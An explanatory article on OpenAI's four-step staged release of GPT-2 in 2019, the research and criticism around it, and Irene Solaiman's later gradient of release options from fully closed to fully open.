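# Staged release of AI models: GPT-2 and Solaiman's gradient of release

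## How OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps

Staged release is the practice of making an AI model, or a family of models, available in steps, with time between the steps to study the effects. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-generating model from OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published it in four sizes over the next nine months. In 2023 Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report on that release, placed developers' options on a gradient of release, from fully closed to fully open. The choice matters because a developer who publishes a model for download cannot get it back.

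### Models, weights and publication

A language model assigns probabilities to stretches of text. GPT-2 learned to do this by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which lets it write a continuation of an opening line. Training produces a list of numbers called weights, and the parameter count is how many there are. The largest GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported record scores on several standard tests of language modelling.

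Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. OpenAI gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it writes reviews for a given star rating and product category.

Researchers in 2019 expected laboratories to share weights routinely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed to BERT, a language model that Google had published in full less than six months earlier and that had already led to much further research. Hugh Zhang, in his Gradient article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, believed that no AI laboratory before OpenAI had refused to open-source its work for safety reasons.

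In all four public releases of GPT-2, OpenAI published the model's weights. Publishing weights is irreversible, because a developer can delete the file from its own site but cannot monitor, correct or withdraw the copies others have downloaded. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers, people use it through a web page or app, and the developer can end the service.

### From February to November 2019

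| Date | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating samples |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Outputs of all four models, part of the training text, a baseline for detecting GPT-2's text |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the first six months, template legal agreement |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Detection model, updated report |

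OpenAI's first posts listed the three smaller models as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. In a note in its public *gpt-2* code repository, OpenAI attributes these figures to an error.

In February OpenAI withheld the weights of the three larger models, the training code and the dataset because it was concerned about misuse. It said people could use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. The concern was more about cost and volume than quality, since GPT-2's output was unreliable. OpenAI said it took a few tries to get a good sample. The model wrote reasonable text about half the time on topics common in its training data, and its mistakes included describing fires that burned under water.

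In the same post, OpenAI also conceded that withholding the weights would not stop others from obtaining the capability, because some researchers could already reproduce and publish the results. OpenAI hoped only to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give the field more time for discussion, so it is fairest to judge the February decision as an attempt at delay.

In February 2019, OpenAI called its partial release of GPT-2 an "experiment in responsible disclosure", admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. It did not present the release as the first of four steps, set a schedule for the larger models, or commit to publishing them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes February as the start of a staged process, but it was written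 later.

Popular accounts have reduced all this to the phrase "too dangerous to release". A day after the announcement, Cockburn (2019) attributed that judgement to OpenAI in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* repeated the attribution seven years later. The phrase does not appear in OpenAI's February post, which cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", a weaker claim. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, emphasised what OpenAI did not know more than any known danger. BetaNews' *Fake news* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had to experiment to find out what such models could and could not do, and that many outsiders were better at thinking up malicious uses. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the "too dangerous" headline overwrought.

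OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in a May update to the original post, defining it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications for society and evaluate the effects of each stage. OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter model together with sample outputs from all four sizes, about 250,000 for each model and sampling setting. This let outside researchers study the larger models' output without having the models themselves.

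In the update, OpenAI also listed the factors it had weighed. These included how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human work this still took, and how likely others were to replicate the model and how soon. OpenAI also considered evidence of actual use, experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe, proofs of concept such as the review generator, demand for beneficial uses, and advice from experts and stakeholders. It did not explain how much each factor counted or what finding would have stopped the release, and it remained uncertain about some of the factors. The prospect of replication seems to have strongly influenced the decision. OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest and substantially less risky than the largest, and added that many actors could already train something similar.

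OpenAI came closest to stating a condition for release in August, when it said it planned to publish the last model within a few months but might change the plan because of a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model. It published the last model in November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse. By then other developers had released larger language models, so there was less reason to withhold this one. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

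### How research partners got the larger models

In its May update, OpenAI introduced partnership-based sharing alongside staged release. This was a form of gated access that let organisations OpenAI had approved work with models the public could not yet download. By August it had four partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation written by language models, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could misuse GPT-2. The University of Oregon worked on bias in the model's outputs. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning.

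Partners signed a non-commercial legal agreement and received the model for their research, drew samples from it through a secure interface, or did both. With the interface, OpenAI kept the weights and could cut off access. Once it had given a partner a copy of the model, it had to rely on the contract for protection.

Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of that contract. The partner could use the model only for purposes written into the agreement, could not pass it to third parties or use it commercially, and had to report on its research every four weeks. It had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly capped. These terms let outsiders examine the models before the public could,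 but they also gave OpenAI a narrow veto over research meant to inform its own release decisions. The approach was hard to extend because each agreement took detailed negotiation and every additional partner raised the chance of a hack or a leak.

### The reception in 2019

Criticism began at once. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative. They thought that GPT-2 was nothing special and that publicity was OpenAI's only possible motive for withholding it.

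Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, acknowledged that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of its predecessor. But he thought technical novelty was the wrong test. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by the samples, and he argued that the hard part of developing technology has often been showing that something can be done at all. As for publicity, he had yet to find a critic who had properly engaged with the OpenAI researchers' writing on malicious uses of AI.

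His post also contains a rough estimate of how much delay OpenAI had bought. The earlier GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so a model ten times the size would need about eighty for the same month. Ten rented servers with eight processors each, at $7.34 an hour per server, come to roughly $50,000, and Howard doubled this to allow for trial and error. Someone in less of a hurry could buy the equipment for about $20,000 and wait ten months. (He assumed that OpenAI had published its code. It had published only the code for generating samples, so anyone replicating the model also had to write the training code.)

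Based on these figures, Howard expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months to succeed. He welcomed that delay, comparing it to the warning that security researchers give before they publish the details of a software flaw. He was more troubled by the price, because $100,000 would shut out small research groups but not a foreign power that wanted to run a disinformation campaign. The delay would therefore also hold back people who might build defences. His answer on whether OpenAI should release the model was "Frankly, I don't know."

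In the open letter, Zhang argued for open science and distinguished destructive technologies, such as weapons, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do. Zhang's example was Photoshop, since people have learned to be sceptical of photographs because they know that anyone can doctor one. By this reasoning, secrecy slowed the public's education. It also kept researchers from checking OpenAI's results and building on them. Zhang feared that other laboratories would follow OpenAI's example, but accepted a short delay if OpenAI committed to a date. The Photoshop argument works best for false news. It is weaker for spam and automated abuse, where much of the harm comes from the volume of material that even sceptical readers have to wade through. The Gradient also ran a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which questioned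 the assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but it objected to how OpenAI had done so. OpenAI had let some journalists try the full model before the announcement but had not given academic researchers access, and it had published a list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. EFF also rejected the comparison with responsible disclosure, the computer security practice of withholding details of a flaw until the vendor has fixed it and then publishing them. Machine-written text has no vendor who could issue a fix, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model. The May update partly addressed these objections by promising gradual release and giving some academics access, but it still set no dates.

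Ryan Calo, a University of Washington professor who had commented on a draft of OpenAI's post, thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model made sense. Stanford CIS's *This AI is so good at writing* connects his view with the recent arrival of convincing computer-generated faces, which someone could combine with fluent text to make credible bots.

In August 2019, Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later projects. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 with a fellow student, was more critical, saying that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

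### The dispute of 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* revisited the company's approach to GPT-2. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, to arrive suddenly. Developers who expect this can prepare only by practising on present systems, treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI wrote was its approach to GPT-2. It now regards progress as continuous and prefers iterative deployment, in which a developer learns from the use of each system how to make the next one safe.

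Miles Brundage, the second author of the 2019 report and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected on X. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally, sharing lessons at each step, and that this foreshadowed iterative deployment. He insisted that none of it depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He also thought a burden of proof was being set up that would require anyone urging caution to have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

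The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account of the motive. The February post is about spam, impersonation and false news, and does not discuss AGI. But in August, Clark told MIT Technology Review that a field able to build AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating such evidence. He came close to calling GPT-2 a rehearsal, though nothing he said assumed a sudden break. Brundage's word "incrementally" also fits the months from May onward better than February, when OpenAI had announced no further steps.

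The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended OpenAI's caution in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that nobody in 2019 understood what the full model's impact might be, and that the worry looks silly only in hindsight. In his view, the point of iterative deployment is to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still turn it off, and OpenAI did this with GPT-2. That is only partly right. OpenAI could close a partner's sampling interface or postpone the next size, but it could not turn off any model whose weights it had already published.

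## What the nine months of GPT-2's release showed

What OpenAI learned between releases could change its plans only for the model sizes it had not yet published. By November 2019 it had surveys of readers, tests of detection software, a study of extremist propaganda and its own monitoring of online forums, and it knew that several groups had rebuilt the model. Most of this evidence came from people with ties to the company. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who ran the surveys, and the three Middlebury researchers who studied extremism also co-wrote the 2019 report.

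### Whether readers believed the text

Kreps, of Cornell University, and McCain tested whether GPT-2's writing could pass for a newspaper article. They took a New York Times story about the United States seizing a North Korean cargo ship, gave the model the first one or two sentences and let it write the rest. Between July and September 2019 they surveyed about 500 people for each of the three larger models through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read either the real article or a synthetic one and rated how credible it was.

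Kreps and McCain showed respondents only the best output, keeping a few texts out of every 20 or 25. They were imitating a propagandist with good English and time to edit. According to the study's *Appendix* (2020), they looked for correct grammar, correct facts and a story that stayed on its subject. One output had wandered from Kim Jong Un to a recipe for Easter cake. But they did not apply these criteria strictly. Texts that the *Appendix* lists as shown to respondents contain both of its examples of errors that should have ruled a text out: a congressman who chairs a nonexistent committee, and the statement that "DPRK" stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father.

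Solaiman and colleagues report that people found the 355-million-parameter model's texts credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the figure for the real article. In August OpenAI cited 72% for one group of readers of a synthetic text, against 83% for the original. Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots*, a reprint of Kreps and McCain's article, describes four groups, three of which read synthetic texts. That matches the July round of the survey, which used the 355-million-parameter model. The 72% that OpenAI cited while deciding about its larger models therefore probably describes a model it had published in May.

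Hand-picked texts reveal little about spam or mass disinformation, because the people producing it have no time to choose among texts. On 16 and 17 October, Kreps and McCain ran a new survey using stories that had not been hand-picked. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of the same article, and a short program removed stray advertisements, newsletter sign-ups and unfinished last lines without discarding any story. About 200 people per model each read a different story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers added up the ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

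The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million and 6.91 for the full model. Each step roughly doubles the number of parameters, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in samples of this size. The full model's advantage lay mostly in its top scores. Nineteen of its readers gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. Kreps and McCain expected the gap in averages to become statistically significant with more respondents, so their result supports calling the full model slightly better rather than no better.

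The survey was also limited to one opening sentence on one subject. The respondents were better educated and more Democratic than Americans in general, which the researchers thought would make them harder to fool. Nobody in the October survey read the real article, so its scores don't measure how close the models came to human writing. In their comments, some readers noticed mistakes or missing sources but still called a story credible because it sounded plausible. Several suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written the story.

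*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) also tested whether generated stories change readers' views, as distinct from whether readers believe them. In this experiment, the full model continued immigration stories from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News. Reading them did little to change anyone's views on immigration. This is somewhat reassuring about a single false article, but less so about a large number of them. The journal published the result a year after the last release, too late to inform OpenAI's decision. Kreps and colleagues disclose that OpenAI gave them early access under a non-disclosure agreement and employed Brundage.

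### Detecting machine-written text

Solaiman and colleagues tested whether software could spot synthetic text. They used the simple detector that OpenAI published in May, which compared how often words and pairs of words occur in human and machine-written text. On an even mix of the two, where guessing would be right half the time, the detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest.

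Those figures apply at "temperature 1", where the software draws each word according to the model's unaltered probabilities. Restricting the choice to the 40 most likely words made the output much easier for the detector to identify, with accuracy of 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. But in an experiment by Daphne Ippolito and others that the report cites, human raters found text written under this kind of restriction harder to recognise. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without updating the detector, the detector's accuracy fell to 76%.

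For the November release, OpenAI built a stronger detector from RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. It recognised the full model's output with about 95% accuracy on passages of roughly 350 words, and with more than 90% accuracy on passages of about 70 words. A detector trained on the largest model's output also worked well on text from the smaller models, but one trained on a small model's output worked poorly on text from a large one. This is a problem for staged release, because defenders get the small model first. OpenAI had partly addressed it in May by publishing sample outputs from all four model sizes.

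OpenAI did not think 95% was enough for a detector working alone. In August OpenAI had estimated that a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. The reason is that human posts far outnumber synthetic ones on most sites. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are synthetic and that the detector makes mistakes equally often on both kinds:

| Detector's error rate | Synthetic posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
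|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

A detector that sounds accurate would thus wrongly flag five people for every machine it caught. OpenAI recommended combining detectors with human judgement and with metadata, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share one internet address. GLTR, a tool that highlights words to which a language model assigns low probability, raised untrained readers' accuracy at detecting generated text from 54% to 72%.

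The Middlebury centre on terrorism and extremism tested detection in a harder case, using GPT-2 models fine-tuned on writing from four extremist ideologies. Its researchers examined whether the output stayed true to the source. They had no direct measure of ideology, so they compared vocabulary and checked whether software could sort the texts by topic. The models quickly learned each ideology's language and produced mostly consistent propaganda, though they occasionally slipped into the opposing side's arguments. The researchers did not test whether the propaganda would persuade or recruit anyone.

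They then ran the texts through the detector belonging to Grover, a fake-news generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. In a small sample, fine-tuning sharply reduced the detector's ability to recognise machine-written text, but it hardly ever mistook human writing for a machine's. The researchers therefore argued that if such a detector flags even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, an investigator has good reason to suspect a language model. This argument depends on false alarms being very rare, because a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about one post in 20 from an innocent network.

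### Monitoring for misuse

To find out what people were actually doing with GPT-2, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and consulted security experts and officials. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible misusers into three tiers. The lowest tier consists of people with few skills or resources, who may act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier consists of competent programmers who could build something like a spam tool. The top tier consists of advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as hackers working for a state.

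OpenAI found people discussing misuse of GPT-2. It attributed this discussion to the press coverage in February, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. OpenAI found a few explicit plans for misuse, but no direct misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code. By November it had seen some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had started work on it.

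The method treats public talk as an early sign of private activity. This is reasonable for amateurs who swap advice on forums, but an intelligence service or a professional criminal group has no reason to announce its plans there. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI's finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" therefore applies mainly to the lower two tiers, which are also the groups the report expected staged release to affect most.

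Even there it could miss a great deal, as an experiment from the last week of October 2019 suggests. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, Max Weiss tested whether a US government site would accept machine-written public comments. The site was collecting opinions on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. Federal agencies have to consider relevant comments before they decide. Weiss fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 18,896 comments about similar requests from other states. The model produced about 179,000 new comments, of which Weiss read 2,082 and kept 1,001.

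A program submitted all of these between 26 and 30 October. The site appeared to block it after 897 comments, but the program continued from other internet addresses. The machine-written comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 the agency received. Weiss then asked 108 people to sort a sample, after checking that they could recognise obvious cases. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. They mostly assumed that a person had written the comments, and identified only 31% of the machine-written ones.

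Weiss told the agency on 4 November, the day before OpenAI published its largest model, and withdrew every comment. This was research, not an attack, so it does not contradict OpenAI's statement. But watching forums would not have revealed the experiment, and Weiss estimated that anyone could repeat it for less than $100. It needed only the model that OpenAI had published in February, so holding back the larger sizes offered no protection against this kind of abuse.

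Weiss had chosen favourable conditions, since the comments were short and a person had thrown out about half of those reviewed. Mass fake commenting also predated GPT-2. In 2017, more than 21 million of the 22 million comments on US net neutrality rules showed signs of simple search-and-replace software. Researchers could expose that campaign because the same phrases kept recurring, a clue that was missing from Weiss's comments because GPT-2 wrote each one afresh.

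### Students who rebuilt the model

OpenAI had expected others to replicate GPT-2, and two of the public attempts came from students. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Google lent him the computing power through a research programme, and he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

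Discussions with other researchers changed Leahy's mind. He also learned, with OpenAI's help, that his model was much weaker than he had thought. On WikiText2, a standard test of how well a model predicts text, it scored 43.79 against GPT-2's 18.67, where lower is better. In an *Addendum* to his decision, Leahy judged its text generation less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2's. He still withheld the model, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one. His experience shows that a model can match another's size and hardware without matching its performance, although he believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them.

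Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no background in language modelling, got closer. They adapted Grover's code, collected their own training text by following links from Reddit, and trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* reported results similar to OpenAI's on most tests. The team valued the computing, which Google had again donated, at about $50,000, in line with Howard's estimate for a single run. They published their weights in August, more than two months before OpenAI did.

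Gokaslan and colleagues argued that withholding the model would achieve little because many other people could do what they had done. They also argued that defenders needed large language models, which were the best available means of detecting text from other language models. There was good evidence for the claim about replication, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

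The argument about defence was weaker. It relied on a finding by Grover's developers that a text generator was the best detector of its own output. OpenAI's later results partly contradicted this, because a detector built from RoBERTa outperformed one built from a GPT-2 model of equal capacity. OpenAI trained the RoBERTa detector on samples of GPT-2's writing, which it could publish without releasing the weights. Defenders do need the weights to study what fine-tuning does to a model, as Middlebury's researchers did, but OpenAI had met that need through a private agreement.

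Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and published smaller versions, because motivated people could replicate the results anyway. They had also been largely unable to find out how far other groups had got, since laboratories tend to keep unfinished work private, so OpenAI did not know how much time it could gain by delaying release. Some developers did follow OpenAI's example. Grover's developers initially held back their larger models, and the start-up AI21 Labs released its text generator only in a size comparable to the GPT-2 models then public. But the cost of replication kept falling, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model of GPT-2's class at around $20.

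### What could have stopped the last release

OpenAI drew opposite lessons from its two sets of survey results. In August it became "generally more cautious about releasing language models" because people had believed synthetic articles almost as often as real ones, though it published the 774-million-parameter model in the same announcement. In November it became "more inclined to release" because the largest model had scored only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter one.

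The two statements are compatible because OpenAI had changed what it was comparing. In August it compared GPT-2's writing with the New York Times, and in November it compared one version of GPT-2 with another that was already public. The November comparison makes more sense for a developer that cannot take back the earlier model, since it can still control only the added risk. But it also makes the developer less likely to refuse a release, because several small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single step looking alarming.

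The October survey found one clear jump in credibility, between the 355-million and 774-million-parameter models. But OpenAI had already released the larger of the two in August, two months before anyone measured the average output of either. The survey could inform only the decision to release the final model, which turned out to differ little in credibility from the 774-million-parameter one.

Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and the best detector fell well short of the accuracy OpenAI wanted. OpenAI had said that a partner's findings might stop the release, but neither result did. In OpenAI's defence, neither problem was limited to the largest model, since people could already fine-tune the smaller ones and evade detectors with them. Solaiman and colleagues also tested for bias and found no statistically significant difference between the two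 largest models on gender, race or religion. They could also point to practical uses of GPT-2, including grammar correction at Grammarly and a tool that completes programmers' code.

A large jump in the last survey, or a visible disinformation campaign using the 774-million-parameter model, might have delayed the release of the final model. It is harder to see what would have led OpenAI to cancel it. A comparable model had been public since August, so withholding OpenAI's would have done little to limit access to such models. OpenAI also had to publish the final model to complete its test case.

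## Solaiman's gradient, from fully closed to fully open

In 2019 OpenAI was deciding when to publish the next size of GPT-2. By 2023 developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other media, had more options. Some kept their models private, others ran them behind a web page or let other people's programs use them, and a few published everything. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged these options on a line from closed to open, based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. By then Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models and funded the paper, but the paper treated every level as a trade-off and recommended none of them for all systems.

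### What a developer can release

Solaiman sorts the parts of an AI system into three groups. The model itself covers the weights and any means of querying, adapting or studying them. Components for risk analysis, which help outsiders judge what the model might do, include training data, test results, documentation and information about the workers who helped adapt the model. Components for replication help others build an equivalent, and include the technical paper, the training code, the settings and the records of the training run. The groups overlap, since rebuilding exactly the same model also requires its training data.

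A developer can therefore withhold a model and still release much of what others need to build one. OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 in February 2019 but published a technical paper, which belongs to the replication group, and by August two students had trained a model of the same size. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) separates "direct" assets, which let people use an existing model, from "indirect" ones, which help them build another. It argues that a sufficiently detailed paper could be as good as the model for a well-funded group, although in practice papers leave out too much.

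### The six levels

Solaiman's paper has at least one example of each level:

| Level | Example | What outsiders can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Gopher, a DeepMind language model | Read what the developer announces, if anything | Control all use and research |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 | Study each stage as it comes out | Monitor misuse and study harms before the next stage |
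| Hosted | Midjourney, an image generator | Enter prompts and see the results | Filter, log and end use |
| API | GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2 | Connect programs, run large tests, sometimes fine-tune | Track users, limit volume and end use |
| Downloadable | OPT-175B, a Meta language model | Run, inspect and alter the model | Set licence terms, with little control afterwards |
| Fully open | BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research community | Also study the training data and code | Document the system, with little control afterwards |

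Hosted access lets people do little beyond typing a prompt and reading the result. An API lets them send many queries from a program, which makes systematic research possible. EleutherAI, a research collective, used OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models, which OpenAI had not disclosed. A downloadable release includes the weights, and a fully open release adds everything else, including the training data.

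Developers offering hosted, API or downloadable access can also choose whether to gate it, admitting only people they have approved. Fully open systems, by Solaiman's definition, have no gate. A developer that runs the model itself can withdraw approval later, but once it has sent out the weights, an approved researcher can pass them to a colleague without the developer finding out. Solaiman still considers gated downloads a useful, though unreliable, barrier. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's language model LLaMA 1, released in March 2023, as evidence that developers struggle to enforce such restrictions. OpenAI had used both kinds of gated access for GPT-2, giving some partners an interface and others a copy of the model.

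### What openness costs the developer

More open releases make it easier for outsiders to audit and research a system. They also spread power beyond the few companies that can afford to build one. But the developer loses control over misuse.

Solaiman asks developers to weigh six considerations: the concentration of power, unequal performance and other social harms, misuse, auditability, accountability when harm occurs, and the value judgements involved in restricting access. Some of these don't clearly favour either open or closed release. The risk of misuse is the usual argument for closing a system, but people can attack a model even when they can only query it. The need for auditing is an argument for openness, but an enormous dataset is hard to audit even once it is published, and Solaiman found few tools for doing so. A developer that blocks harmful output has to decide what counts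 as harmful, and people in different cultures disagree about what to block. Its filter may also be unable to distinguish sexual content from non-sexual nudity.

Most of the safeguards Solaiman lists depend on the developer running the model. Rate limits cap how much each user can generate, logs reveal patterns of harmful use, and user accounts let the developer ban people who break the rules. None of these works on a copy running on someone else's computer, and users can remove the content filters from a downloaded model. Licences still apply, and those for BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion forbid certain uses, but such terms are hard to enforce when the developer cannot see how people use the model. The developer can also retrain the model and publish a safer version, but cannot make anyone switch to it.

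Some measures still work after a model is published. Documentation remains useful, as does software that detects the model's output, although OpenAI found with GPT-2 that fine-tuning can weaken detection. Solaiman also mentions encrypting the weights so that only users with a key can run the model. In theory this could preserve some control after a download, but the paper cites research showing that many such schemes do not withstand attack. Kapoor and colleagues add that many people run open models through hosting companies, and a developer might be able to arrange some monitoring with those companies.

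### Release trends from 2018 to 2022

Solaiman plotted prominent systems by date and by level of release. Developers mostly released language models openly until GPT-2, after which closed and restricted releases became more common. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally near the open end, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. With image, audio and video systems included, both the total number of systems and the number of closed ones rose sharply after 2021. Google and DeepMind had the most closed systems. OpenAI restricted access without closing it completely more often than any other company. The systems nearest the open end came mostly from smaller organisations founded to be open, such as EleutherAI.

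This sequence cannot show that GPT-2 caused the change, and Solaiman does not claim that it did. Over the same years, models grew larger, more big companies learned to build them, and OpenAI began selling access through an API. Any of these could have encouraged secrecy even without GPT-2's example.

Solaiman also describes the list of systems as non-exhaustive and leaves out fine-tuned and updated versions. Each system is listed at the level of its first release, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019. A system that started closed and opened up later would still count as closed, which could make the period look more closed than it was.

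Solaiman's finding also depends on which systems are counted. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by the UK's competition regulator that open release was the most common approach among publicly disclosed models as of August 2023. The two findings are compatible because a count of all disclosed models gives more weight to small developers than a chart of prominent ones does.

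### Staging as a path, not a level

Staged release is the only one of the six levels that describes a change over time, and a developer can start and finish it at various levels. The other five describe what outsiders can do with a system at a given moment. OpenAI released the GPT-2 family one model at a time, but each model was downloadable from the day it was published. Yet the gradient places GPT-2 next to fully closed systems and further from the open end than ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI did not release.

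GPT-2 does not quite fit Solaiman's definition either. Solaiman describes staged release as taking place over a predetermined period, but OpenAI set no dates in February or May 2019. Solaiman uses DALL·E 2, an image generator, to illustrate hosted access, even though OpenAI widened access to it in steps, first through its own interface and then, seven months later, through an API.

In 2022, the year before Solaiman's paper, Liang and colleagues treated time as a separate dimension. They urged developers to move beyond a "simplistic one-dimensional view" of release and proposed asking what to release, to whom, when and how. Staging is part of their answer to "when", with the developer either releasing more or admitting more people at each stage. They also wanted conditions for moving to the next stage, such as a minimum period for analysis and a safety standard for the model to meet, which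 OpenAI had not set for GPT-2.

Kapoor and colleagues likewise describe staging as a change in access over time. Withdrawing a model after release is also such a change. When Bommasani and colleagues redrew the gradient in December 2023, they left out the staged level. They also divided API access by whether users can fine-tune the model, and fully open release by whether the licence restricts use.

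The term "staged release" has become vaguer since GPT-2. According to *staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people now often apply it to models available only through an API, where it means starting with a narrow release and using the initial period to find and fix problems.

### The break between API and download

The move from API access to downloadable weights is harder to reverse than the other steps, which an evenly spaced line doesn't show. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer that has kept its weights can respond to misuse by restricting access. Once it has published them, it can stop only new downloads, and only from sites that cooperate.

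Bommasani and colleagues mark this break in their version of the gradient by grouping the three levels at which the weights are public. Kapoor and colleagues go further and divide all models into open and closed, depending on whether the weights are widely available. They call this split "reductive, but useful", which seems right for a question about control. It is little help in judging how safe a closed model is, because attackers can get past the safeguards on closed models, and customers who fine-tune one through an API may undo its safety training. But the developer can still close the customer's account or shut down the service.

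A developer can sometimes give deeper access to a model without giving up more control. Liang and colleagues suggest letting researchers work with a model's weights on computers that the developer controls. They could then do work that an ordinary API does not allow, such as developing new fine-tuning methods, and the developer could still end their access. This access is deeper than an API's but easier to withdraw than a download, so it has no obvious place on Solaiman's gradient.

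### Scoring the components separately

A single position on a line also does not show which parts of a system the developer has published. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) instead score 14 aspects of openness separately, including training data, code, weights, documentation and licence. Each aspect scores 1 if open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed. They applied the method to 40 text generators and six image generators whose developers described them as open.

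They mainly compare BloomZ, a version of BLOOM that follows instructions, with Meta's Llama 2. People can download the weights of both, although Meta requires them to fill in a form first. BigScience also published BloomZ's source code, detailed documentation of its training data and several peer-reviewed papers. Meta published only scripts for running Llama 2 and described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". About a third of the text generators came with little beyond their weights.

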